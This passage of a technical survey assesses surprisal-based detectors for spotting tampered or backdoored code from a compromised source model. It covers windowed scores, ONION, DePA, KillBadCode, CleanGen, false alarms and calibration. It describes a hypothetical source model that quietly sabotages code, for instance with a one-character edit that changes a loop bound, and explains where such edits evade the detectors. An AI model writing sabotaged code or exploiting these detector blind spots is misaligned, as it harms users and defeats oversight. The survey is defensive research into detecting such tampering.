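A window score divides the program into stretches of fixed length, averages the surprisal in each and keeps the highest average. In a 40-token window, the five-token edit adds 0.5 nats to the average however long the program is. The edit determines the score only if its window has a higher average than every unedited window, and a 4,000-token program has about a hundred windows.

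The table applies the bell-curve model from the previous section, with the edit inside one window and differences in style affecting all windows equally. The AUROCs for windows are approximate.

| Tokens | Token noise (s) | Whole-program average | Highest 40-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 4,000 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 4,000 | 1.7 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

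Windows help in every row, but much less at the noise level of 1.7 that SantaCoder's measurements suggest. Even those figures are probably optimistic, because real surprisals are skewed and one strange but harmless string can raise a whole window's score. A narrower window strengthens the edit's effect but behaves more like the single-token maximum, while a wider one dilutes it again. An edit that straddles a boundary loses part of its effect unless the windows overlap, and overlapping adds more windows to compare.

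The available measurements are for prose. In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied systems that look up documents and pass them to a language model. The detectors used surprisals from GPT-2, a small older model, to find documents that attackers had planted in the collection. Across five collections and four kinds of attack, detection accuracy was 0.41 to 0.76 for whole-text perplexity and 0.71 to 0.84 for windowed perplexity.

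The paper defines accuracy as the share of all texts classified correctly, but in most rows of its results, accuracy and the share of planted texts missed add up to 1. The reported accuracy therefore looks like recall, the share of planted texts caught. If so, whole-text perplexity did worse than guessing in one test, where it caught 41% of the planted texts and flagged 70% of the clean ones. Windowed perplexity caught 73% of the planted texts and flagged 19% of the clean ones.

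Cheng and colleagues designed RAGuard, a detector that splits each text into two parts. It flags a text if the difference between the two average surprisals, or the higher of the two, is unusual compared with 1,000 texts sampled from the collection. Taking the difference removes any stylistic quirk that runs through the whole text. For a 400-token program whose halves are normally equally predictable, the five-token edit shifts the difference by a full standard deviation instead of half of one. But the edit could be in either half, so the detector has to treat a shift in either direction as suspicious, and the AUROC stays at 0.64. RAGuard caught at least 91% of the planted documents, but it also had a check that flagged texts too similar to the user's question. That check would not work for code, because an honest program should match the request.

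### Combining many weak signals

Several slightly altered lines may not stand out individually, but they may give the program too many mildly unusual lines. To test for this, a screener can give each line a p-value, the share of ordinary lines of the same type that are at least as surprising. In an untouched program, about 5% of lines should have a p-value below 0.05. For 100 independent lines, the expected number is 5, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so finding 12 would be 3.2 standard deviations above the expected number.

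*Higher criticism*, a standard statistical test, makes this comparison at every possible cut-off and keeps the largest discrepancy. With N lines and p₍ᵢ₎ as the i-th smallest p-value, it computes

HC = maximum over i of √N × (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎ × (1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

The test suits scattered changes, such as a few rewritten sentences in a long document. A single altered line typically raises the number of lines below 0.05 from about 5 to 6, which is less than half a standard deviation. An extremely unusual line can still determine the score, but scoring by the single worst line would also detect it.

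Lines of code are also far from independent. A program that uses an obscure library may have a dozen surprising lines for that one reason, but the test would count them as a dozen separate pieces of evidence.

### Deleting one token at a time

Windows and maximums measure how surprising a piece of code is where it stands. A deletion test instead removes the piece and measures whether the rest becomes easier to predict. Qi and colleagues published the best-known version, ONION, in 2021 as a defence for prose. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, give its score for each word as

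suspicion = perplexity of the text − perplexity without the word

In prose, an attacker's trigger is often a word unrelated to the rest of its sentence. Deleting it makes the sentence fluent again, so the perplexity falls and the word gets a positive score.

Working with average surprisal shows why the test transfers badly to code. Let u be the surprisal of the deleted token, a the average over n tokens, and g the total amount by which the remaining tokens become harder to predict. The average falls by

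(u − a − g)/(n − 1)

For a stray word in prose, u is high and g is often negative, because the next words fit better without it. Deleting a token from code usually breaks the grammar. The line `return total / count;` had an average surprisal of 0.494 nats, and `count` had a surprisal of 1.609 nats. Without `count`, a semicolon follows the division sign. If the semicolon's probability drops from 95% to 0.2%, g is 6.16 nats, and the deletion raises the average by 1.26 nats. The line needs some name in that position, so deleting a wrong name would also break the grammar, and the deletion score can miss the error.

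When an attacker inserts a whole statement, deleting one of its tokens breaks the statement. In an example from Sun and colleagues, every token of the inserted statement had a negative score, while ordinary tokens such as `static` had positive scores. `static` is an optional keyword in C, so the surrounding code often remains valid without it.

A cut-off of zero makes the problem worse. With g at zero, any token with above-average surprisal gets a positive score. Sun and colleagues tested ONION with CodeLlama on 20 combinations of task and poisoning strategy. In all 20, it flagged a larger share of clean samples than of poisoned ones, on average about 71% compared with 32%.

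Entropy-delta, the measure for ranking patches, avoids the broken grammar because it compares a line with a working replacement, but a screener usually doesn't have one.

### Deleting one line at a time

A line of code is often a complete statement, so deleting it does less damage to the grammar. *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (Tsai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a detector called DePA, short for "dead code perplexity analysis". Dead code is code that never runs. Attackers insert it into training samples as a trigger, and a model trained on those samples learns to behave differently when the trigger appears.

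DePA makes one copy of the program for each line, with that line missing, and computes the perplexity of the task description followed by each copy. Let Pᵢ be the perplexity without line i, in a program of n lines. The score of line i is

Sᵢ = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ − Pᵢ)/(n − 1)

A line's score is the average perplexity of the copies that still contain it, although the paper calls this the line's perplexity. DePA flags a line if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the program's mean score.

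The formula simplifies. The mean of the scores equals the mean of the perplexities, and subtracting it from Sᵢ gives

Sᵢ − mean(S) = (mean(P) − Pᵢ)/(n − 1)

The standard deviation of the scores is also 1/(n − 1) times that of the perplexities, so the factor cancels:

(Sᵢ − mean(S))/SD(S) = (mean(P) − Pᵢ)/SD(P)

DePA therefore flags a line when deleting it lowers the perplexity by an unusual amount compared with deleting other lines. Suppose deleting each line of a six-line program in turn gives perplexities of 1.62, 1.60, 1.64, 1.30, 1.61 and 1.63. The mean is 1.57 and the standard deviation is 0.12, so the fourth value is 2.2 standard deviations below the mean and DePA flags that line. DePA's printed algorithm squares the values before standardising them, which keeps the lines in the same order but could move one across the cut-off.

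Standardising also removes much of the dilution. In a longer program, deleting any one line changes the perplexity less, but the standard deviation of these changes shrinks too. However, a longer program also has more legitimate lines that could exceed the cut-off. If the changes follow a bell curve, 6.7% of legitimate lines exceed it. The chance of at least one false flag is then about 42% for a program of 8 lines, 85% for 27 and 94% for 40.

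Tsai and colleagues inserted dead code into 5% of the samples in four collections of Python programs and scored the samples with CodeLlama. They compared DePA with ONION, which they ran with both CodeLlama and the much smaller CodeGPT. F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of recall and *precision*, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. Localisation measures how accurately each method identified the inserted code within a poisoned sample.

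| Measure | DePA | ONION |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.28 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.61 |
| Localisation | 0.85 | 0.20 to 0.41 |

With 5% of the samples poisoned, flagging every sample would give an F1 of 0.095, so ONION's lower results are no better than that. DePA's F1 of 0.28 is still low. If it caught every poisoned sample, only about one in six flagged samples would be poisoned. Raising the cut-off from 1.5 to 1.9 standard deviations increased the F1 to 0.45. That is a large gap, although the paper describes the two results as comparable. Choosing the cut-off from test results would overstate how well DePA works on new data.

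DePA's main advantage may be locating the suspicious part of a sample that a reviewer already distrusts. Two standard Python checkers, Vulture and Pylint, identified none of the inserted code as dead. They mainly detect unused names and plainly unreachable statements, whereas the inserted code sat behind conditions that were never true at run time.

The samples were very short, however, averaging between 8 and 27 lines depending on the collection. In MBPP, which had the shortest programs, a single insertion made up 23% of the code, while the five-token edit in a 400-token program makes up only 1.25%, so dilution was mild in the MBPP test. DePA's localisation averaged about 0.94 on MBPP and 0.98 on HumanEval, which also has short programs, but about 0.75 on APPS, where programs averaged 27 lines.

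Dead code is also an unusually easy target for a deletion test, since nothing else in the program depends on it. Sun and colleagues compared 20 poisoned snippets with 20 clean ones that contained dead code written by the original programmers. By the researchers' measure, the programmers' own dead code lowered perplexity by 0.267, while the inserted code raised it by 0.150. Inserted code seems to stand out because it doesn't fit its surroundings.

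Sabotage that changes what the program does may fit the surrounding code much better. If an attacker changes `<` to `<=` in the first line of a loop, deleting that line leaves the loop's body without a loop, so the rest of the program becomes harder to predict and the altered line looks indispensable. The same happens if an attacker weakens a function that later lines call. A line-deletion test can therefore rate the lines where tampering would matter most as the least suspicious.

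Deletion also requires more model passes. ONION needs one for every token and DePA needs one for every line, so with the same CodeLlama model, ONION processed about 4 samples per minute and DePA processed 88. With three judges and five candidates of 40 lines each, DePA would still take 600 passes, compared with 15 without deletion. On APPS, it processed only 5 samples per minute.

### Adding up deletions over a whole dataset

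Sun and colleagues kept token deletion but stopped trying to judge each sample separately. Their method, KillBadCode, looks for tokens that make code less natural again and again across a training set. It works as follows:

1. Train a 4-gram model on a small set of clean code.
2. Delete each token of each training sample in turn and record any fall in average surprisal.
3. Add up the falls for each distinct token over the whole dataset.
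4. Treat the ten tokens with the largest totals as triggers, and discard every sample that contains any of them.

Suppose deleting a planted token lowers average surprisal by 0.05 in each of 200 samples, while deleting an unusual but legitimate name lowers it by 0.30 in each of three. A test on single samples would rank the legitimate name as more suspicious. Summed over the dataset, however, the reductions total 10 for the planted token and 0.9 for the legitimate name.

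The researchers poisoned 1% of the samples for four tasks, including defect detection and code search, using five strategies for each. KillBadCode removed every poisoned sample in all 20 tests. The paper gives an average false-positive rate of 8.3%, although the 20 rates it lists average 6.8%. Those rates ranged from 0.5% to 23.4%, and the strategy that renamed variables produced the highest rate in every task.

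At a poisoning rate of 1%, a false-positive rate of 8.3% means that roughly nine in ten discarded samples are clean. This is acceptable when preparing training data, because there are plenty of other samples. On the defect-finding task, a model trained on the remaining data was 61.7% accurate, and one trained on the poisoned data was 61.9% accurate. Discarding honest answers to a particular request would be a more serious problem.

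KillBadCode's most surprising result concerns the choice of reference model. The table shows one of the defect-finding tests.

| Reference model | False-positive rate | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gram model | 3.8% | 100% | 20 minutes |
| CodeBERT | 65.2% | 59.9% | 6.5 hours |
| CodeLlama | 92.9% | 100% | 21.3 hours |

With so little context, a 4-gram model makes several bad predictions in a row after an unfamiliar token. Sun and colleagues argue that the neural models are less sensitive to the insertion because they can use the rest of the program to predict the next tokens. Under the 4-gram model, deleting the planted token had, on average, about 13 times the effect of deleting the next token on the list. Under CodeBERT, several ordinary tokens had larger effects than the planted one. This single test suggests that a stronger reference model does not always make a better detector.

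How the code was split into tokens mattered just as much. Average recall on the defect-finding task dropped from 100% to 8% when CodeBERT's tokenizer replaced CodeLlama's. The researchers suggest that CodeBERT's larger tokens can hide a short trigger inside a longer name.

KillBadCode needs the trigger to recur across samples. Its recall stayed at 100% with as few as 1,000 samples, but at a poisoning rate of 1%, even those would contain about ten copies of the trigger. With a single candidate, there is no such repetition, and the sum over the dataset shrinks to the deletion effects in one program, so an unusual but legitimate name again scores highest.

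A company could add up deletion effects over thousands of programs that one source model had written. In principle, this might expose a model that kept inserting the same web address or package name, but it would do little against one that sabotages code rarely or in a different way each time. A screener also has to find damage in the output, such as an exploitable bug, which must be part of working code. KillBadCode and DePA instead look for triggers in training samples, and a trigger can be a meaningless token.

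### The probability ratio

All the scores so far depend on the reference model alone. McDanel leaves out the source model's own score because a compromised model would favour its sabotaged code, but that favouritism is itself evidence. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, use it by dividing the source model's probability for each token by the reference model's:

probability ratio = P_source(token) / P_reference(token)

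The logarithm of the probability ratio is the token's surprisal under the reference model minus its surprisal under the source model. If the source model gives a rare but legitimate name a probability of 0.05 and the reference model gives it 0.02, the ratio is 2.5. If the source model gives a planted token 0.95 and the reference model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 950. Both tokens are unlikely under the reference model alone, with surprisals of 3.9 and 6.9 nats. The ratio separates them better because both models spread probability over several options when a legitimate choice is free.

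CleanGen applies the ratio during generation. The source model generates four tokens at a time, and the reference model scores all four in one pass. If a token's ratio is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces it with the reference model's choice and discards any of the four that come after it. The source model then continues from there.

No probability can exceed 1, so the ratio can reach 20 only if the reference model assigns the token a probability of 5% or less. As a result, CleanGen keeps many ordinary tokens, but it also misses plausible edits. If a compromised model assigns `<=` a probability of 95% and the reference model assigns it 10%, the ratio is 9.5, and CleanGen keeps the token.

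The next table shows how often five attacks succeeded when the request contained the trigger. The compromised models each had about 7 billion parameters.

| What the attack did | Without CleanGen | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Steered the sentiment of answers | 35% | 2% |
| Inserted a line into generated code | 45% | 0% |
| Promoted a brand | 20% | 0% |
| Attacked through several turns of conversation | 65% | 2% |
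| Attacked through a single request | 77% | 3% |

With the threshold changed to 5, 10 or 50, no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time. On ordinary requests, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens, and scores on a helpfulness test barely changed. Generating each token took 1.3 times as long on average. Another defence, which removed some of the source model's weights, also stopped the code attack completely, but it cut the helpfulness score from 5.02 to 2.90.

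Only one of the five attacks involved code, and it inserted a conspicuous message that had nothing to do with the request. A reference model would assign such a message a much lower probability than a subtle change to a condition, so the 0% is weak evidence about the kind of bug a careful saboteur would choose.

The code attack also showed that averaging the ratio's results can bring back dilution. In the other four attacks, CleanGen generally replaced a larger share of tokens when the trigger was present. In the code attack it replaced a smaller share, because the planted message was only a small part of the program. Replacing individual tokens stopped the attack, but the share of replaced tokens would not have revealed it. A user ranking finished candidates would do better to use the highest ratio in each one.

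The ratio requires more access than the other scores, because the user needs the source model's probability for every token it writes. This mostly limits the method to open models.

CleanGen also needs a reference model with the same tokenizer, because the two probabilities have to refer to the same token. Li and colleagues made theirs by training openly available Llama models on 2,000 examples. The reference model doesn't have to be entirely clean, as long as the same attacker has not compromised it. If both models had learned the same sabotage, both would assign it a high probability and the ratio would be close to 1. When Li and colleagues used reference models that other attackers had compromised, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time.

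*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-tested defences against a newer attack on text tasks. ONION left the attack almost intact. The other defences also failed, except for CleanGen when it used a clean reference model trained for the same task.

A reference model suited to the task may matter even more for code. In the 2024 tests, the source and reference models were of similar size and mostly came from the same family. A much stronger source model would often give high probabilities to correct tokens that get low probabilities from a small reference model. If the source model gives the right function name a probability of 0.95 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the ratio is 95, and CleanGen replaces the name with a worse one.

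## False alarms: harmless code that the reference model finds unusual

CleanGen raises a false alarm when it replaces a correct name. Every score based on surprisal produces false alarms, because harmless code can differ from the reference model's training data for many reasons.

Suppose programmers at a company record messages with their own function, `log_event`, 80% of the time and with `print` the other 20%. A reference model trained on public code gives the two names probabilities of 5% and 95%. The expected surprisal at that position has two parts:

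expected surprisal = entropy of the company's choices + mismatch

Here the entropy is 0.50 nats and the mismatch is 1.91, for a total of 2.41. The mismatch, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can be reduced by further training on the company's code, but it reaches zero only if the model's probabilities match the company's actual habits. The entropy is the same under any model. Neither depends on whether the code is harmful.

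A program that follows good security practice can therefore score badly. Suppose it checks a downloaded file against a SHA-256 checksum, a string of 64 hexadecimal digits that is effectively random. Any model that has not seen the string before will assign it about 256 bits of surprisal, or 177 nats. If the checksum adds 40 tokens to a 400-token program that averages 0.30 nats per token, the average rises to 0.68. The five-token edit in the earlier example raised it only to 0.35. Subtracting the model's entropy at each position would remove most of this false alarm, because entropy is also high where the model spreads its probability over all the possible digits.

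### Languages, comments and the choice of model

The second version of the study by Kotti and colleagues is the most detailed comparison of perplexity across languages. They sampled 161 files in each of 14 languages from 881 GitHub projects and scored them mainly with the three-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2. C#, Go and PHP were among the most predictable languages, along with Java, while C, R and Perl were among the least predictable, along with Shell.

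Kotti and colleagues found only weak evidence for their summary's claim that strongly typed languages, which restrict what kind of value a variable can hold, have lower perplexity. The six strongly typed languages did not differ significantly from the eight scripting-oriented ones (p ≈ 0.06), and C, which the researchers counted as strongly typed, was among the least predictable. A language's release year was a better predictor of its perplexity, which tended to be lower for newer languages (a correlation of −0.68). The researchers found no reliable link between perplexity and a language's share of LLaMA's training projects, although 14 languages are too few to rule one out.

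Comments hardly changed how programming languages ranked by perplexity when the researchers scored 2,232 files with and without them. But comments raise perplexity, so a well-commented program could rank as more unusual than the same program without comments.

When Kotti and colleagues repeated the measurements with 12 models, they found that the models largely agreed on which languages were predictable. The median correlation between two models was about 0.95, and the lowest was above 0.85. The perplexity values still differed between models, which a correlation can hide. If one model's values were all twice another's, the correlation would still be 1, but a cut-off chosen for the first model would let far too much code through under the second. The order of the languages was less stable when the researchers kept the model and changed the files. Across nine languages that also appeared in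 an older collection, the rank correlation was 0.73.

### Project conventions

Project-specific vocabulary causes some of the most extreme false alarms. Sengamedu and Zhao (2022), in *Neural Language Models for Code Quality Identification*, describe a tool built at Amazon to find misspelt names and awkward code. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 2.7 million Java files. The tool reported a token if its probability was below 0.00001 and an alternative had a probability above 0.99.

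In one file from the NetBeans project, a method received a value called `removable` and stored it in a field called `canRemove`. Nothing was wrong with the field's name, but the general model gave its first token a probability of only 0.0000054, compared with 0.99 for the first token of `removable`. The resulting surprisal of 12.1 nats was more than half of the total that the five-token edit added.

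As a remedy, Sengamedu and Zhao made a separate model for each repository by training the general model further on 70% of the repository's methods. They then measured average surprisal on the remaining 30%. The table shows this average in bits per token and how far the extra training lowered it. The last column comes from a second pair of models, for which they replaced every name and literal value with a placeholder, leaving only the code's structure.

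| Repository | General model | Repository model | Fall, full code | Fall, structure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NawaMan | 2.94 | 0.82 | 72% | 62% |
| ucarGroup | 2.39 | 1.08 | 55% | 45% |
| cping | 2.43 | 1.31 | 46% | 28% |
| webmetrics | 2.42 | 1.51 | 38% | 31% |
| netbeans | 2.35 | 1.53 | 35% | 14% |

On average, the extra training halved the surprisal of the full code but reduced that of the bare structure by only slightly more than a third, so the project's names are much of what a general model lacks. These reductions may be somewhat overstated, because a random split can put near-copies of a method in both the training and test sets.

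The NetBeans repository model had seen `canRemove` in other methods, so it lowered the probability of `removable` to 0.79, and the tool no longer reported an error. In another case, a method lacked the usual keyword that controls which other code may call it, as did other methods in the same file. The general structure-only model gave the method 2.25 bits per token, above the tool's limit of 2, but the repository model gave it 1.61.

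Extra training is not always practical, and a user can get part of the benefit by placing project files before the request. The surprisal of each token then becomes

−ln P(wₖ | project files, q, w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

The tokens of the project files do not count towards the score. If one of those files uses `canRemove`, the model might raise the name's probability from 0.0000054 to 0.2, which would cut its surprisal from 12.1 to 1.6 nats. Ray and colleagues' cache model used the rest of the file as context in the same way. Every candidate needs the same project files, because otherwise a lucky choice of context could decide the ranking.

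Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, used context in this way to look for intruders in computer systems' activity logs. Their detector, trained only on logs of normal activity, condenses the preceding entries into a few extra tokens and computes the perplexity of the current entry given those tokens. They report that the context improved detection by more than further training on the logs could explain, though log entries are more repetitive than code.

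Both remedies can hide sabotage if the project already contains some. A flaw that the source model has repeated across a repository will look like a convention to the reference model, so the source model's earlier output should stay out of the training data and the context.

### New libraries and rare algorithms

A reference model cannot have learned the function names in a library released after its training. Three unfamiliar names at 9 nats each would add 27 nats when first used, more than the five-token edit adds. Putting the library's documentation in the context should lower that figure.

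However, an attacker's package is also new to the model, and giving the model the package's documentation would make it look familiar too. Judging whether a package is trustworthy requires checking its publication history and source code, and surprisal adds little.

Unusual algorithms raise the score even when they use only old functions. One method that Sengamedu and Zhao present packs many yes-or-no values into the bits of large integers and reads them back with shifts and masks, which is a legitimate way to save memory. The structure-only model gave the method 2 bits per token, while 95% of the methods in a sample of 150,000 scored 1.51 or less. Sengamedu and Zhao classified it as hard to read, which is fair, but it would be a false alarm in a screen for tampering.

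Eleven developers reviewed a sample of the tool's reports. They rated 34 reports of unnatural code useful and 22 not useful, and were unsure about 20. Sengamedu and Zhao report 60.7% accuracy, which excludes the unsure cases; including them lowers it to 45%. Developers often found a report useful because it helped readability, so even the useful reports were mostly not about harm.

### Human-written and machine-written code

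Shi and colleagues measured human code as much more surprising than machine-written code, but they used CodeLlama both to write the code and to score it. *One Size Does Not Fit All* used separate models for writing and scoring. GPT-3.5 solved 729 programming puzzles in eight languages, and six models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters scored its solutions and those of human programmers.

The table shows AUROCs for telling the two apart, based on 500 solutions of each kind per language. The first two columns of figures use the average log-probability. The last column shows the best result from any of eight likelihood methods, some of which compare the code with altered copies.

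| Language | Mean over six models | Lowest to highest | Best of all methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 0.78 | 0.64 to 0.88 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.56 to 0.84 | 0.90 |
| C# | 0.69 | 0.49 to 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Java | 0.68 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Rust | 0.64 | 0.39 to 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ruby | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Python | 0.57 | 0.47 to 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Go | 0.55 | 0.42 to 0.73 | 0.73 |

The study suggests that C and C++ programmers show more personal style because they write more of the basic functionality themselves, while Python's libraries lead people and models to the same short solutions. That does not explain why Go scored lower than Python. The choice of scoring model mattered as much as the language. On the same Rust programs, machine-written code was much more predictable than human-written code under one scoring model (0.90) and less predictable under another (0.39).

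Results varied less with the model that wrote the code. The mean AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, 0.65 for Gemini 1.0 and 0.69 for Llama 3.1. Length had a larger effect, with the mean rising from 0.61 for solutions of up to 20 lines to 0.78 for those of more than 50.

With current models, the difference in likelihood between human and machine-written code may have disappeared. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one model summarise a human-written file as a specification, then had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or GLM-5.2 write a new file from the specification alone. Further tests used other models as writers, and files that a model had only partly written or edited. Across all the tests, six likelihood methods had average AUROCs between 0.475 and 0.518, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of human files, the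 methods caught less than 1% of the files with machine-written code.

Xu and colleagues conclude that machine-written code is no longer more predictable than human code when the writer works from a specification. Another possible explanation is that the scoring model may have seen some of the human files in training, since they came from public repositories. Their own detector reached about 0.85 by comparing the probabilities from two versions of one model, one trained on machine-written files and the other on human-written files. Machine and human code therefore still differ in ways that a plain likelihood score does not detect.

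Some of the differences are visible without a language model. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, collected 117 answers from StackOverflow and 411 programs from nine open models, all for security-related tasks such as storing passwords. A classifier using simple features identified the source correctly 93% of the time, compared with 78% for always guessing "model". Length, the presence of functions and the number of imports mattered most, and security features mattered less. Forum answers are often fragments, so they differ more from the models' programs than complete human-written programs would.

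Mixing human and machine code in one group of candidates can badly skew the ranking. In a hypothetical group of five 400-token candidates, the averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, as in the earlier bell-curve model. Three are untampered machine-written programs, one is a machine-written program with the five-token edit, and one is a sound human program that averages 0.2 nats more than the untampered machine code. The tampered program ranks first about 14% of the time, and the human program less than 1% of the time.

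Subtracting a standard correction for human authorship would be risky, because the perplexity gap between human-written and machine-written code depends on the programming language and the scoring model, and may be close to zero for the newest code-writing models. It is safer to rank machine-written candidates only against each other and to judge a human-written version by tests and review.

### How many alarms are real

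False alarms outnumber real ones when tampering is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 snippets contain tampered code and a detector catches all 100. At KillBadCode's reported false-positive rate of 8.3%, it would also flag about 822 of the 9,900 clean snippets. Reviewing all 922 alarms at ten minutes each would take about 154 hours.

In general, if π is the share of tampered snippets, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

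share of alarms that are real = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The next table shows how many false alarms come with perfect recall at three false-positive rates.

| Tampered snippets in 10,000 | Real alarms | False alarms at 8.3% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 822 | 99 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 829 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 830 | 100 | 10 |

Assuming perfect recall is generous, because at a false-positive rate of 1%, average surprisal would catch only about 3% of 400-token programs with the five-token edit. If 10,000 snippets included 100 such programs, the screen would raise about 3 real alarms and 99 false ones.

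False alarms also cluster in certain kinds of code. Suppose a tenth of the clean snippets are Shell scripts, and a single cut-off flags half of them but only 3.7% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is about 8.3%, but 60% of the false alarms are Shell scripts. Reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong with these scripts may stop looking closely at Shell.

### Filters and rankings

A filter compares each candidate with a cut-off, so it can accept or reject all of them, whereas a ranking always selects one. If a filter wrongly flags 8.3% of clean candidates, and these errors are independent, it will flag at least one candidate in 35% of requests that produce five clean ones. A ranking misjudges the same candidates but flags none of them. The user receives a different candidate, which matters little if the candidates are equally good.

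Ranking also works better than filtering for unusual requests. If the user asks for code that needs a new library, the unfamiliar names raise the surprisal of every candidate. A filter may reject them all, but their order stays roughly the same. Ranking fails when only one candidate uses the new library or a rare algorithm, because that candidate drops to the bottom even if it is the best.

A ranking selects a winner even when every candidate is bad, so a user can also compare the winner with a cut-off. If the winner is too surprising, a person reviews it or the user requests new candidates. This check produces few false alarms, since all five clean candidates would have to exceed the cut-off, but it would rarely stop a tampered candidate that has already ranked above several clean ones.

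### Calibration on clean code

A cut-off is meaningful only relative to the scores of clean code. To calibrate one, a user scores a collection of clean programs with the same reference model and sets the cut-off at the level that only 1% of them exceed. The user then checks whether the false-alarm rate stays the same on a second clean collection. Kotti and colleagues did not calibrate their perplexity values or test whether those values predicted defects. They advise teams that want to flag files for review to choose their cut-offs locally.

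The clean programs should be in the same language as the candidates and of similar length. In the earlier bell-curve example, the scores of 400-token programs have a mean of 0.30 nats and a standard deviation of 0.10, so the cut-off for a 1% false-alarm rate is 0.53. Scores vary more for shorter programs, so the same cut-off would flag about 10% of clean 40-token programs and only 0.4% of clean 4,000-token ones. The rate for short programs is probably even higher in practice, because a program's first tokens have little context and make up more of the average when the program is short.

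The comparison code also has to match the candidates in authorship. A company's old code is convenient to collect, but if people wrote it and a model wrote the candidates, a cut-off based on it may be in the wrong place. Programs that several trusted models wrote for similar requests would make a better comparison.

The collection also has to be large. With 500 clean programs, the 1% cut-off depends on the five highest scores, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be half or nearly double the intended one. With 10,000, the standard error of that rate falls from 0.44 to 0.1 percentage points. Most users won't have that many clean programs for every combination of language, length and author, so they will have to merge some groups and accept less accurate rates.

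A badly placed cut-off can make a detector useless. In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) tested two detectors of machine-written code on solutions to 18 programming problems. Both labelled almost everything as machine-written, including the human solutions. Djire attributes this to detectors becoming outdated as code-writing models change. But one detector, GPTSniffer, was designed to recognise ChatGPT's code, and ChatGPT was among the seven systems tested, so an unsuitable cut-off is at least as likely to be the cause.

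A well-calibrated cut-off can keep false alarms rare on new code. Xu and colleagues set theirs to flag 1% of human files, then applied the unchanged detector to 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. It flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of them. That detector was trained to recognise machine authorship, so the result does not show that plain perplexity would be as stable.

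## Harmful code that the reference model finds ordinary

Every score described so far works only if the harmful tokens are less probable than the ones they replace. If they are equally or more probable, D in the dilution formula is zero or negative, and a finer-grained score does not help. Suppose a reference model gives an 80% probability to the start of an unsafe statement and 20% to the start of the safety check that should come before it. The unsafe version then has 1.39 nats less surprisal at that point. This lowers its average by about 0.0035 nats over a 400-token program and by 0.035 nats over a 40-token window, so the window score gives the unsafe version ten times the advantage.

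### Insecure code that models write by default

Harmful code can score as ordinary wherever the usual way of writing something is insecure. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) gave seven models 500 ordinary programming requests in areas where mistakes create security holes. Its analysis tool found at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. By subject, it was 87% for integer arithmetic, 67% for memory allocation and 25% for cryptography.

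One flaw appeared in code from all seven models. A C program that needs room for n integers usually requests n × 4 bytes. If the machine computes this product in 32 bits, the product wraps around when n is very large. For n = 2³⁰ + 1, the result is 4 bytes, enough for one integer instead of more than a billion, and the program then writes past the end of the memory it was allocated. A safe program first checks that n is small enough, but none of the models included this check consistently.

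Blain and Noiseux say that most public C code lacks the check, and they suggest that the models learned this omission from it. They did not measure how often training code includes the check. Their explanation fits the results of a smaller experiment with 50 requests and five models, in which an instruction to write secure code lowered the overall vulnerability rate only from 64.8% to 60.8% and barely changed the rate for memory allocation.

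The seven models ran at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, so nearly every token in the insecure programs was the most likely one at its position under the model that wrote it. A reference model that makes the same predictions would also score the unchecked allocation as ordinary, and the missing check adds no surprisal.

The 55.8% figure warrants some caution because Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the analysis tool. For 1,055 of the programs, the tool used a solver called Z3 to find a value that triggers the fault. But the tool's overflow test let n take any value, while other code in a real system may limit it. The researchers tried to exploit seven of the findings and succeeded with six. They expected more capable models, such as Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to behave similarly but did not test them.

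Other researchers, using other detectors, also found that insecure code is common. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) gave five open code models 1,404 requests in eight languages. Depending on the model, 27% to 32% of first answers were insecure, although this includes incomplete answers and answers that mixed code with prose. In *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on cryptographic tasks in Python. Asking explicitly for secure code reduced some flaws but did not reliably eliminate them.

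### Vulnerable functions and their fixes

A direct test would score vulnerable functions and their corrected versions under the same model. A search found no published test of this kind. Al-Kaswan and colleagues' comparison of buggy and fixed Java statements gives some reason for optimism, but a security fix often adds a check that most code lacks, so it could well raise surprisal. *CIPHER* provides material for a test, since each of its 150 tasks pairs a secure program with a vulnerable one that differs by a minimal edit.

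In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) used similar pairs to test models' verdicts rather than the likelihood of the code. A model got a pair right if it called the original function vulnerable and the fixed one safe. A model that ignored the code and called each function vulnerable with probability p would get a pair right with probability p(1 − p), and exactly backwards with the same probability. The rate of right pairs minus the rate of backwards pairs therefore shows whether the model responds to the fix.

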